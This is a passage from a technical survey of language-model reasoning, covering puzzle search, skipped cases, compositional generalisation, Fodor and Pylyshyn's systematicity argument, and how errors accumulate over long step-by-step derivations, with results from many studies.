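Models can also write a program to do the search. When Pati and colleagues let models run Python code, Sonnet's score on the harder set rose to 70.5%, and 60% of its code runs used loops that tried one possibility after another. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote working SAT solvers specialised for particular kinds of formula.

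### Logic-grid puzzles

A logic-grid puzzle, or zebra puzzle, gives clues such as "the cat's owner lives directly left of the doctor" and asks who lives in each house, with which pet and which job. There are (N!)ᴹ ways to fill in a grid with N houses and M properties, which is 216 for three houses and three properties and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six of each.

Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, tested small open models on 1,000 such puzzles. A version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters solved 99.4% of those with fewer than 1,000 possible grids, but only 6.5% of those with more than 10¹⁰. Its answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which probably explains part of the drop. This ordinary version solved 70.9% of all the puzzles, while the "thinking" version, which writes longer chains, solved 35.5%. The token limit is a simpler explanation for that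 difference than the one Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest, which is that extended reasoning confused the model. The best score without a solver on the public leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, by o3-mini, so much larger searches are possible in text.

Sharp drops also occur on other puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found them across nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and graph colouring, with models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Models that did well on one kind did not reliably do well on others.

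### Skipped and repeated cases

A search program usually keeps a list of the cases it has tried and another of those still to try. A language model can refer back to its own text, but nothing makes it do so. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, calculated what happens if a model sometimes skips a branch. If q is the chance at each decision that it keeps the branch leading to a particular solution, then its chance of finding at least one of m solutions in a tree of depth d is

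p = 1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

For a model that keeps the right branch 99% of the time, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 99.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 6.4% |

The formula treats the solutions as independent, although solutions in the same tree often share branches. It still shows how a model that skips cases could appear almost perfect on shallow problems with many solutions but fail on deeper ones.

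Lu and colleagues measured skipping directly by asking six reasoning models to list every distinct order of a set of items that could include duplicates. For example, the letters A, A and B have three distinct orders: AAB, ABA and BAA. All the models, even o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest in the test, found a smaller share of the orders as the number of possible orders grew, though smaller models declined sooner.

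The models also repeated cases. In the 24 game, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, Sonnet 3.7 tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, several times before finding 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, switched between two failed ideas about 90 times until it reached its token limit.

Backtracking is useful when it leads to a case the model hasn't tried, but models don't always backtrack when it would help. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that in models trained on other models' reasoning, an opening word such as "Okay" or "Alright" consistently triggered backtracking. The choice of strategy was related to irrelevant wording rather than the structure of the problem.

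More backtracking also tends to accompany wrong answers. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 chains that Qwen3-8B wrote on 60 AIME problems. The incorrect chains contained more revisions, and more bursts of revision late in the chain. Difficult problems can lead to both revisions and errors, so this doesn't show that the revisions caused the errors. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) similarly found that longer chains on zebra puzzles went with lower accuracy when models chose the length themselves, but the pattern was weaker when researchers set the length. This suggests that part of the effect came from harder puzzles producing longer chains.

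### When an incomplete search does better

A complete search may take far too long to be useful. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof has 100 steps and ten valid steps are available at each point. A program that tries every sequence in turn may have to examine 10¹⁰⁰ of them. A model that picks a useful step 95% of the time would complete all 100 steps in about 0.6% of its attempts, so it would need about 170 attempts on average. Good choices can therefore matter more than a guarantee of covering every case.

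The proofs that AI produced in 2026 are strong evidence that models can make such choices. With the proofs that Aaronson discussed, OpenAI and Anthropic settled whether VP equals VNP, a question that dates from 1979. An exhaustive search of possible derivations could not have found a proof like that in a realistic time.

Repeated sampling gives a model a weak form of completeness. Every token has a nonzero probability, which prevents the model from being sound but also gives any proof short enough for it to write some chance of appearing. A program that keeps sampling and passes every attempt to a proof checker will therefore find such a proof eventually, with probability 1. But if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the search needs 1/p attempts on average, which could take longer than any computer will run. The guarantee also disappears if the software drops unlikely tokens. Failed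 attempts, however many there are, never prove that no proof exists.

*FormalProofBench* (2026) tested how often models could prove graduate-level theorems by writing proofs that a computer could verify. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 33.5% of them, Gemini 3 Pro on 18.5% and GPT-5 on 17.0%. Some failures may have come from difficulty with the formal language, since a model can have the right idea for a proof and still write it in a way the checker rejects.

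## Whether known parts combine into new wholes

Inference rules are useful because they apply to combinations that nobody listed in advance. The Hop rule led from "Sam is a wumpus" to "Sam is slow", and it would work just as well on a chain of five thousand "every" statements. Three terms describe this kind of reuse.

*Compositionality* means that a whole depends on its parts and how they are arranged, so we can replace 2 + 3 with 5 in (2 + 3) × 4 and still get 20. *Systematicity* means that anyone who can handle some combinations can handle related ones. For example, people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". *Productivity* means that a finite set of parts and rules covers cases of any length. For example, the schoolbook method of addition works for numbers with any number of digits.

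A system can be systematic without being productive. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 contains 3 + 2 as well as 2 + 3, but not 100 + 1.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that neural networks could not explain why human thought is systematic. Their target was connectionism, the theory that the mind works like a network of simple connected units. They defended the older view that thinking operates on structured symbols. The argument runs roughly as follows:

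1. Human thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves Mary without also being able to think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbols with parts would explain it. If the first thought consists of symbols for John, loving and Mary in a certain arrangement, a person who has that thought already has everything needed for the second. Inference works the same way, since a rule that goes from "A and B" to "A" applies whatever A and B are.
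4. In a connectionist network, units can stand for things, but the only relation between units is that the activity of one affects another. A unit for "John loves Mary" need not share any part with a unit for "Mary loves John".
5. A network could therefore have one thought without the other, and connectionism doesn't explain why people never do.

A connectionist might respond by building a network whose representations do have parts. According to *Systematicity redux*, this creates a dilemma. If connectionism can't account for systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind. If it accounts for systematicity by implementing a symbol system, the network is just the hardware for that system, and connectionism is no alternative to the symbolic theory.

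The argument from productivity is similar, but it assumes that people could in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that the argument from systematicity needs only the weaker claim that nobody's abilities consist of unrelated items.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the fourth premise because connectionists had already tried many ways of putting structured representations into networks, so structure could not separate the two sides. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that such networks only implement symbols. *Connectionism and the language of thought* argues that the dilemma itself rests on the same misunderstanding as the hypothesis that people think in sentence-like symbols.

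The second half of the dilemma matters to psychologists, but it is no objection to a language model, because someone who wants a model to handle new combinations has no reason to mind if it does so by implementing a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accepted that networks can implement one. Their argument is therefore compatible with networks succeeding, but it implies that being a network is no reason to expect success.

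Written steps supply part of what the third premise requires. A chain of thought consists of symbols with reusable parts, such as the word "Sam" in "Sam is a yumpus" and "Sam is slow". But the network must also treat those parts the same way in every sentence, and nothing in its design ensures that it will.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that training could make a network as systematic as people. They trained a transformer on many small invented languages. In each language, the network received examples of phrases translated into coloured dots and had to translate new ones. In one language, "fep" meant repeating something twice and "gazzer" meant repeating it three times.

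Woydt and colleagues found that this test was less novel than it appeared. Apart from the particular words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation languages used a combination of operations that also occurred among the 100,000 training languages. The researchers also ran each test question ten times. In its worst language, the network answered only 41% correctly and often repeated things three times instead of twice. In another language, it grouped the words in one phrase pattern the same way for most colours but differently for a few. These are among the network's worst cases, but a program that applied the rules would not make such errors.

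Tests like these measure behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about internal representations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse the two. A model can behave systematically on a test by using shortcuts, and it can represent the right parts without using those parts.

One transformer learned to predict taxi routes through Manhattan almost perfectly, but the map implied by its predictions included impossible roads. When researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes. In another transformer, researchers could read off the hidden variables that a task depended on, but the network didn't use those variables, so it failed on new combinations. Some large models have internal vectors that bind names to their properties, but it is unclear how consistently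 the models rely on these vectors.

Behavioural tests also differ in how much they demand. Vegner and colleagues use three levels proposed by Robert Hadley in 1994:

| Level | What the system can handle |
|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations of familiar words, each in a position where it occurred in training |
| Quasi-systematic | The same, including sentences inside other sentences |
| Strong | Familiar words in positions where they never occurred in training |

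If training includes "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Jim", then "Mary loves Mary" tests only weak systematicity. If "Fae" has appeared only as a subject in training, then "John loves Fae" tests strong systematicity. Researchers can't easily test strong systematicity in a commercial language model, because they don't know what was in its training text. In the most informative studies, researchers therefore control at least part of the training, which usually means using small models.

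### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often answered two questions correctly but failed a question that combined them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this "compositionality gap" as the share of examples in which a model gets from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but fails to get from x to g(f(x)). For instance, a model might correctly name Mary Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein* and 1797 as the year of her birth, yet give the wrong year when asked when the author of *Frankenstein* was born. In the paper's tests, newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, still showed the gap on tasks like this one. The models had to give the final answer directly, so the results are only weak evidence about what they can do with written steps.

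In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on written steps would help. They described each problem as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28, the sum 34, and the final answer, 343. A larger problem has a deeper graph, with more results in sequence, or a wider one, with more results to track at once.

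"Faith and Fate" trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and also on logic-grid puzzles and a task of choosing numbers from a list. Some versions learned only the answers, while others learned scratchpads with the intermediate results. Both did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes used in training. The scratchpad version failed completely on problems whose computation graphs were wider or deeper than those in training. Training for much longer, which cost $40,000 for the scratchpad version alone, made no difference on multiplication.

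Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of a problem's graph to parts they had memorised. For example, a model that has often seen 7 × 9 followed by a carry can reproduce those steps in a new problem without having learned multiplication in general. They found that models did better on problems whose intermediate computations had appeared more often in training, which supports this conclusion.

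Models could also get parts of an answer right by a shortcut. Dziri and colleagues predicted these shortcuts with a measure called relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about part of the answer, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left once we know part of the question. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so knowing them leaves no uncertainty and the measure is 1. A model can learn that 7 × 49 ends in 3 from 7 × 9 alone, and the models did learn patterns of this kind.

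Dziri and colleagues' results are good evidence that GPT-3 had not learned a general method, but they mostly concern productivity. A model that fails on larger problems might still handle new combinations of familiar steps.

### New combinations with and without written steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou tested length and combination separately in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026). Their Atom-Task applies five operations (reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate) to sequences of six symbols. In a three-step problem, a model might have to duplicate a sequence, reverse the result, and then substitute some of its symbols.

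Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on short problems and tested it on problems with up to nine steps. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total, so sets with longer problems had fewer problems.

| Steps in training problems | Writes steps? | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 1 | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
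| 3 | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 and 5 | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

Liang and colleagues tested new combinations by training the model on multi-step problems that never used one of the five operations, which it saw only by itself. When they left out "reverse", the model still solved 87.1% of nine-step problems with written steps, compared with 5.5% without. It did worst when they left out "duplicate", but still solved 66.7% with steps, compared with 3.4% without. If the test problems use the five operations equally often, only about 13% of nine-step problems lack a given operation (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13), so the model must have solved many that combined the left-out operation with others in ways it had not seen in training.

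The format of the steps mattered too. Normally the model wrote down the current sequence and the remaining operations at every step. Removing this information lowered average accuracy on seven-step problems from 85.4% to 67.6%, but hardly affected accuracy on three-step problems.

A theorem in the same paper helps to explain this. Let Rᵢ be the model's average error on the kind of step i found in training, and let Dᵢ be the most that this error could change for the kind of step i in the new problem. Then

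error on the new problem ≤ c × (R₁ + … + R_T + D₁ + … + D_T)

where T is the number of steps and c depends on the number of tokens per step but not on T. An entirely new combination is no obstacle in itself, provided that the individual steps look familiar. Writing out the full state makes them look familiar, because reversing a sequence in the middle of a long problem then looks almost the same as reversing one in a one-step problem. Without written steps, the model has to learn the whole combination at once. The theorem assumes training on correct steps, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

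### Lengths outside the training range

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker generalisation to longer problems. Its questions were about historical dates, such as which of several events happened between the end of the First World War and the moon landing. A question's "depth" is the number of facts it requires, from 2 to 11. Depth differs from the length of an Atom-Task problem because a model can recall the dates in any order.

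A question counted only if the model gave the right fact for several different wordings and also answered each sub-question correctly on its own. This was meant to ensure that failures came from combining facts rather than from not knowing them. Tests of the compositionality gap usually check only the sub-questions. The stricter requirement removed 15–44% of the questions that would otherwise have counted.

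They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning at some depths and tested it at others. The table gives the share of qualifying questions that the model still got wrong.

| Depths in training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6, with more training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
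| 2, 4, 6 and 8, with more training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Training on questions of a given depth helped a great deal at that depth but much less at greater depths. The failure rate at depth 8 stayed above 70% until the training included questions of that depth. These figures are rough, partly because Yu and colleagues grouped depth 7 with depth 4, 9 with 6, and 11 with 8. They also reviewed 251 apparent failures and found that 28% were formatting or scoring problems.

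In another test, the prompt contained all the necessary facts, and the model still failed on 32 of the 36 questions whose sub-questions it had answered correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures.

A shortage of written steps explains more. In the main experiments, the prompt told models to reason in one to four sentences, which leaves little room to recall and compare eight dates. With these short answers, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 56.8% at depth 4 to 92.3% at depth 8. When it could write up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, its failure rates at depths 4, 6 and 8 were 28.6%, 18.8% and 23.1%. The samples were small (at depth 8, longer reasoning corrected three of four failures), but the steep rise in failures with depth largely disappeared.

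Models can also have trouble with arguments that are shorter than those in training. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, trained models to pick out the premises needed for a conclusion from about 40 statements, many of them forming chains like "all a are b, all b are c". GPT-4o-mini was 98% accurate on the shortest chains when its training had included chains that short, but 76% accurate when it hadn't. Leaving the longest chains out of training made almost no difference to accuracy on them (83% and 82%).

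This would be odd for a system that had learned the rule for joining two statements, since every long chain contains short ones. Part of the drop is harmless, because the model sometimes added premises it didn't need. Counting those answers as correct recovers about 9 points. The models in this experiment also output the premises directly, without written reasoning that might have divided a chain into single links.

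### Skills learned without worked examples

In the studies by Dziri and Liang and their colleagues, the models learned from correct worked solutions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, instead used reinforcement learning, so the models had to find the solutions themselves. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The models received a reward for a correct expression and a small reward for the right format.

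Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern of a solution, such as A × B × C + D. This let Park and colleagues test longer problems separately from new patterns. They also made all patterns about equally common in training, because the usual way of generating puzzles produces far more sums than divisions.

After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles. A version with 7 billion parameters solved 75% and 45%. This measure is lenient because it counts a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

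To test new combinations, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A / B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern that extended it. The smaller model still learned to use these patterns, first the three-number one and then its extensions. It had probably seen such expressions in its original training text and could already write them, but before the reinforcement learning it very rarely used them for the puzzles that needed them.

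The shape of a solution affected its difficulty even when the number of operations was the same. Among four-number patterns with division as the last operation, the smaller model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair by another, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, as in 8 / (3 − 8 / 3) = 24. In that example, the model has to write "8 /" before it has worked out that the rest equals one third. Proof search involves the same lookahead problem on a larger scale.

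### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what was new in each test. In Atom-Task, the combinations were new but the steps were familiar, and models did well. Larger multiplications probably changed the steps too, since a model has to find digits in longer numbers and add more partial results. A scratchpad doesn't help much if the model can't carry out the individual steps.

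Liang and colleagues' models also restated everything they needed at each step, whereas Yu and colleagues' models usually had only a few sentences of reasoning. The experiment that removed the restated information and the one that allowed longer reasoning both suggest that models combine parts more reliably when they can write down all intermediate results.

Differences between the models make the comparison less certain. GPT-3 is several years older than Qwen3-4B, which had learned to write long chains of thought before Liang and colleagues trained it. Nobody has repeated the multiplication experiment with the Atom-Task model, or the Atom-Task experiment with GPT-3. These studies didn't test the leading models of December 2026, which may generalize to longer problems much better.

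### How many steps a compositional question needs

*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies what language models can do in principle with questions made up of smaller questions. For example, finding the US state whose highest mountain is lowest requires first finding the height of each state's highest mountain. The paper represents such a question as a tree. The leaves hold given information, and every other node is a sub-question about the nodes directly below it.

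Each node v has a vector x_v. A leaf's answer is its own vector, and the answer to a sub-question is the answer from below that best matches the sub-question's vector:

A(v) = the A(u), among the nodes u directly below v, with the largest inner product ⟨A(u), x_v⟩

This simple rule can evaluate logical formulas if "true" is represented as (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1). A node with the vector (1, 0) works as "or" because it selects "true" if either input is true. A node with the vector (0, 1) works as "and" because it selects "false" if either input is false. In "(true or false) and false", the "or" node gives "true", and the "and" node then selects "false".

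Yehudai and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can answer every such question with n nodes by writing n tokens. It works upward from the leaves, and each token records the answer to one sub-question. The numbers of layers and tokens don't depend on how the parts fit together, so this transformer would handle new combinations by construction. Its vectors have to grow in proportion to log n.

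A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes only about log n tokens can't answer all these questions unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. Yehudai and colleagues leave open whether a number of tokens between log n and n would be enough. If the network's numerical precision is fixed, the lower bounds of Amiri and colleagues imply that the chain has to grow in proportion to n.

Feng and colleagues' arithmetic method needs about n² tokens because it rewrites the whole expression after each operation, much as the Atom-Task models restated their remaining operations. Yehudai and colleagues avoid this by giving the transformer the shape of the tree along with the input, but a language model reading English has to work out the structure itself. Yehudai and colleagues also leave open whether training would produce a transformer that generalises to trees of new shapes and sizes.

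### Whether chains of thought only imitate reasoning

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint*, argue that a chain of thought copies the form of reasoning without the substance. On their account, an instruction to think step by step makes a model more likely to produce text like the worked solutions in its training data. Each step then makes a similar next step more probable. The answer is often right because those worked solutions usually led to right answers.

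They contrast this with "true reasoning", which they define as involving systematic recombination, abstract variables, an understanding of causes, logical consistency, and generalisation to problems with a new structure. They report no experiments, but their account predicts that models will do badly on problems whose structure differs from that of the training examples, that rewording will affect them, and that their mistakes will look plausible. For example, a model might add three-digit numbers by copying the usual carrying procedure but fail at arithmetic in a very unfamiliar notation.

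Some evidence suggests that language models don't reliably apply familiar steps to larger or reworded problems. GPT-3 failed on larger multiplications even when it used a scratchpad, and training on historical questions at one depth helped little at greater depths. Rewording a logic problem in terms of food preferences made DeepSeek-R1's search less orderly.

The results on new combinations are harder to reconcile with the account. Shao and Cheng expect models to perform poorly on structurally new problems. But Liang and colleagues' model used "reverse" correctly in nine-step problems, although this training included no multi-step example of the operation. The model could have copied single steps, but it had to combine them itself. In Countdown, the reinforcement learning provided no worked solutions, and the models still learned to apply patterns that were missing from the training puzzles.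 The 2026 proofs that VP ≠ VNP also settled a question that had no earlier proof to copy.

Yu and colleagues also compared imitation with reinforcement learning directly, using the same model and the same questions at depths 2 and 4:

| Training | Failure rate at depth 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 69.8% |
| Copying correct answers | 63.8% |
| Copying reasoning and answers | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.5% |

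Shao and Cheng could cite the third row, where copying written reasoning made the model slightly worse at combining facts. But the last row suggests that models can learn more than the form of reasoning when training rewards right answers.

The disagreement depends largely on what counts as a pattern. If a pattern is a particular sequence of steps, the experiments on new combinations show that models can do more than copy patterns. If it can be as general as "reverse the next sequence", then copying the pattern amounts to applying a rule, and the two accounts predict nearly the same behaviour. The remaining question is whether the model represents the sequence internally as a variable, and accuracy on such tests can't answer it. Testing models on an unfamiliar notation, as in Shao and Cheng's example, would be more useful, particularly if researchers invented the notation after training and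 explained its rules only in the prompt.

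## How errors build up over long derivations

A forward-chaining program with a correct implementation of Hop can apply the rule a million times, and its last conclusion follows from the premises just as surely as its first. A language model has some chance of making a mistake at every step, so each extra step makes a flawless derivation less likely. A model can also fail on long problems because they need more lookahead, as in DeepRD, or because they are longer than the problems it was trained on. To study the build-up of mistakes separately from these other causes, researchers often tell the model what to do at each step and test how long it can keep following the instructions correctly.

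### The chance of a flawless chain

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability

P(no mistake in n steps) = pⁿ

The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

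| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 steps without a mistake | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 36.8% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 90.5% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

Cutting a model's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests hide such gains, since accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99% look almost the same on a one-step test. But any accuracy below 100% is too low for a long enough derivation. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without error, a model could make only about one mistake per 1.4 million steps.

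The formula depends on three premises:

- *Constant error rate:* step 900 is no harder than step 9.
- *Independence:* a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.
- *No correction:* the model never recovers from a mistake.

Real models violate all three. A rising error rate shortens the horizon, while correction lengthens it. Clustered errors can make flawless chains more common than the formula predicts. For example, if a model makes ten mistakes in one 100-step chain and none in nine others of the same length, its average error rate is 1% per step. The formula would predict that 37% of its chains are flawless, but 90% are.

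*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related objection to applying the formula to single tokens, arguing that grammar and context almost determine most tokens, so errors are concentrated in a few key ones. If a 1,000-token answer had 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and no errors in the rest, it would be entirely correct 82% of the time. The objection is weaker for derivations, because every line contains at least one word, such as "yumpus", that the model has to get right.

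### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested the premises with a simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" was 12 and "house" was −5, the correct totals after those two words would be 12 and then 7. The model didn't have to plan or recall any facts from training.

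Seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did the task without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

The error rate also rose during the task. The growing length of the text or the model's earlier mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when all the past answers were right, so length mattered. It fell further as the share of errors increased. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and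 suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

Increasing model size alone didn't solve this problem. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their past answers were right, but were still less accurate when those answers contained errors.

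Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every past answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, and reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern. For models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, while instructing them to check their own answers helped only partly.

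Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words and looked for the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't sum more than six words that reliably. The table shows the results for four models that could reason before answering, and the error rate per step that the formula would imply.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
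|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

The 50% horizons would be about three times as long as these lengths if the formula held. The lengths don't show that GPT-5 can carry out 2,176 steps that each depend on the one before, because, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, a model can add up parts of a list separately and then combine the totals.

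### Errors that grow, persist or recur

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found that accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate per move would predict. On puzzles about rearranging items, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when the shortest solution had ten moves, 34% when it had 30, and less than 10% when it had more than 50. With a constant error rate, 78% accuracy at ten moves would have fallen to 47% at 30 moves and 29% at 50.

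They therefore let the error rate ε grow with the number of steps d:

ε(d) = ε₀ + c × d

With their values for GPT-4o, the error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of an error-free chain falls to one half after 22 steps, compared with 34 if the rate stayed at 2%. Across the twelve models they tested, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

The models also had to find the moves, so some failures were probably search failures. Guo and colleagues attribute the growing error rate to attention spreading over more and more text. The increase in spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth their model requires. They didn't measure the other proposed cause, weaker attention to the most relevant tokens.

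In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), error rates differed between parts of the task. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers and report whether the code had occurred before. Over 20 runs, the counter was never wrong. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second, when some repeats were further apart and there were more old codes to confuse with new ones.

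Serval also changed the counter in the model's past answer by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. The model was still following the rule, since a program that adds one to a stored value would do the same. But a program's memory rarely changes by accident, whereas a language model can miscopy its own results. When Serval repeated the true count before each record, the model returned to it within two steps.

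*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports a harder test of copying. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a procedure that turns a message into a string of 32 characters. This took 196 calls to small programs that did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Another 71 runs, including some that the researchers aborted during development, produced no answer.

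Pai and Xian conclude that the limit suggested by pⁿ isn't fundamental. However, the formula gives a success rate of 62% over 196 steps when each step is 99.76% accurate. The result is good evidence that the model was very reliable at each step, but it doesn't contradict the formula.

The failures suggest that the errors were not independent. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, and none of the successful runs did. Unrelated slips would not keep occurring in the same place. The success rate also fell sharply when the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Deleting old text can therefore remove either harmful mistakes, as in the running-sum task, or information the model needs to keep its place.

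### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted pⁿ to 6,000 answers on tasks with 5 to 50 steps. In one task, the model rotated and rearranged a 3 × 3 grid. In another, it updated seven variables that always had to have different values. The third involved ten people who formed alliances and rivalries, and each new relationship could imply others. These were the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall:

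| Task | Accuracy at 5 steps | Accuracy at 50 steps | Fitted p | 50% horizon from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 58% | 10% | 0.929 | 9.4 steps |
| Variables | 98% | 55% | 0.987 | 53 steps |
| Alliances | 35% | 5% | 0.863 | 4.7 steps |

The formula describes the variables task well, since 0.987⁵⁰ is 52%. It fits the alliances task badly. With p = 0.863, it predicts 48% accuracy at five steps and 23% at ten, but Claude scored 35% and 5%. The true 50% horizon was therefore probably shorter than 4.7 steps, and the test included no problems short enough to measure it.

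Across all tasks and models, 14.5% of the correct answers came from chains with at least one wrong step. The share was 56% for Claude's correct answers about alliances. The final question in the alliance task concerned only one pair of people, so a model could lose track of the network and still guess that pair's relationship correctly. Chapra and colleagues checked 20 such chains and found none that had reached the answer by a different valid route. The accuracy figures therefore overstate how often the models completed a chain without errors.

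On the variables task, 69.5% of mistakes broke the rule that the variables must have different values. The models often did the arithmetic correctly but failed to keep the variables separate. Asking them to write out the full state at every step did not improve accuracy.

The benchmark tested old models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek chat model, and none was running as a reasoning model. Horizons of five or ten steps are therefore poor evidence about the models in use in December 2026.

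### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long tasks concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

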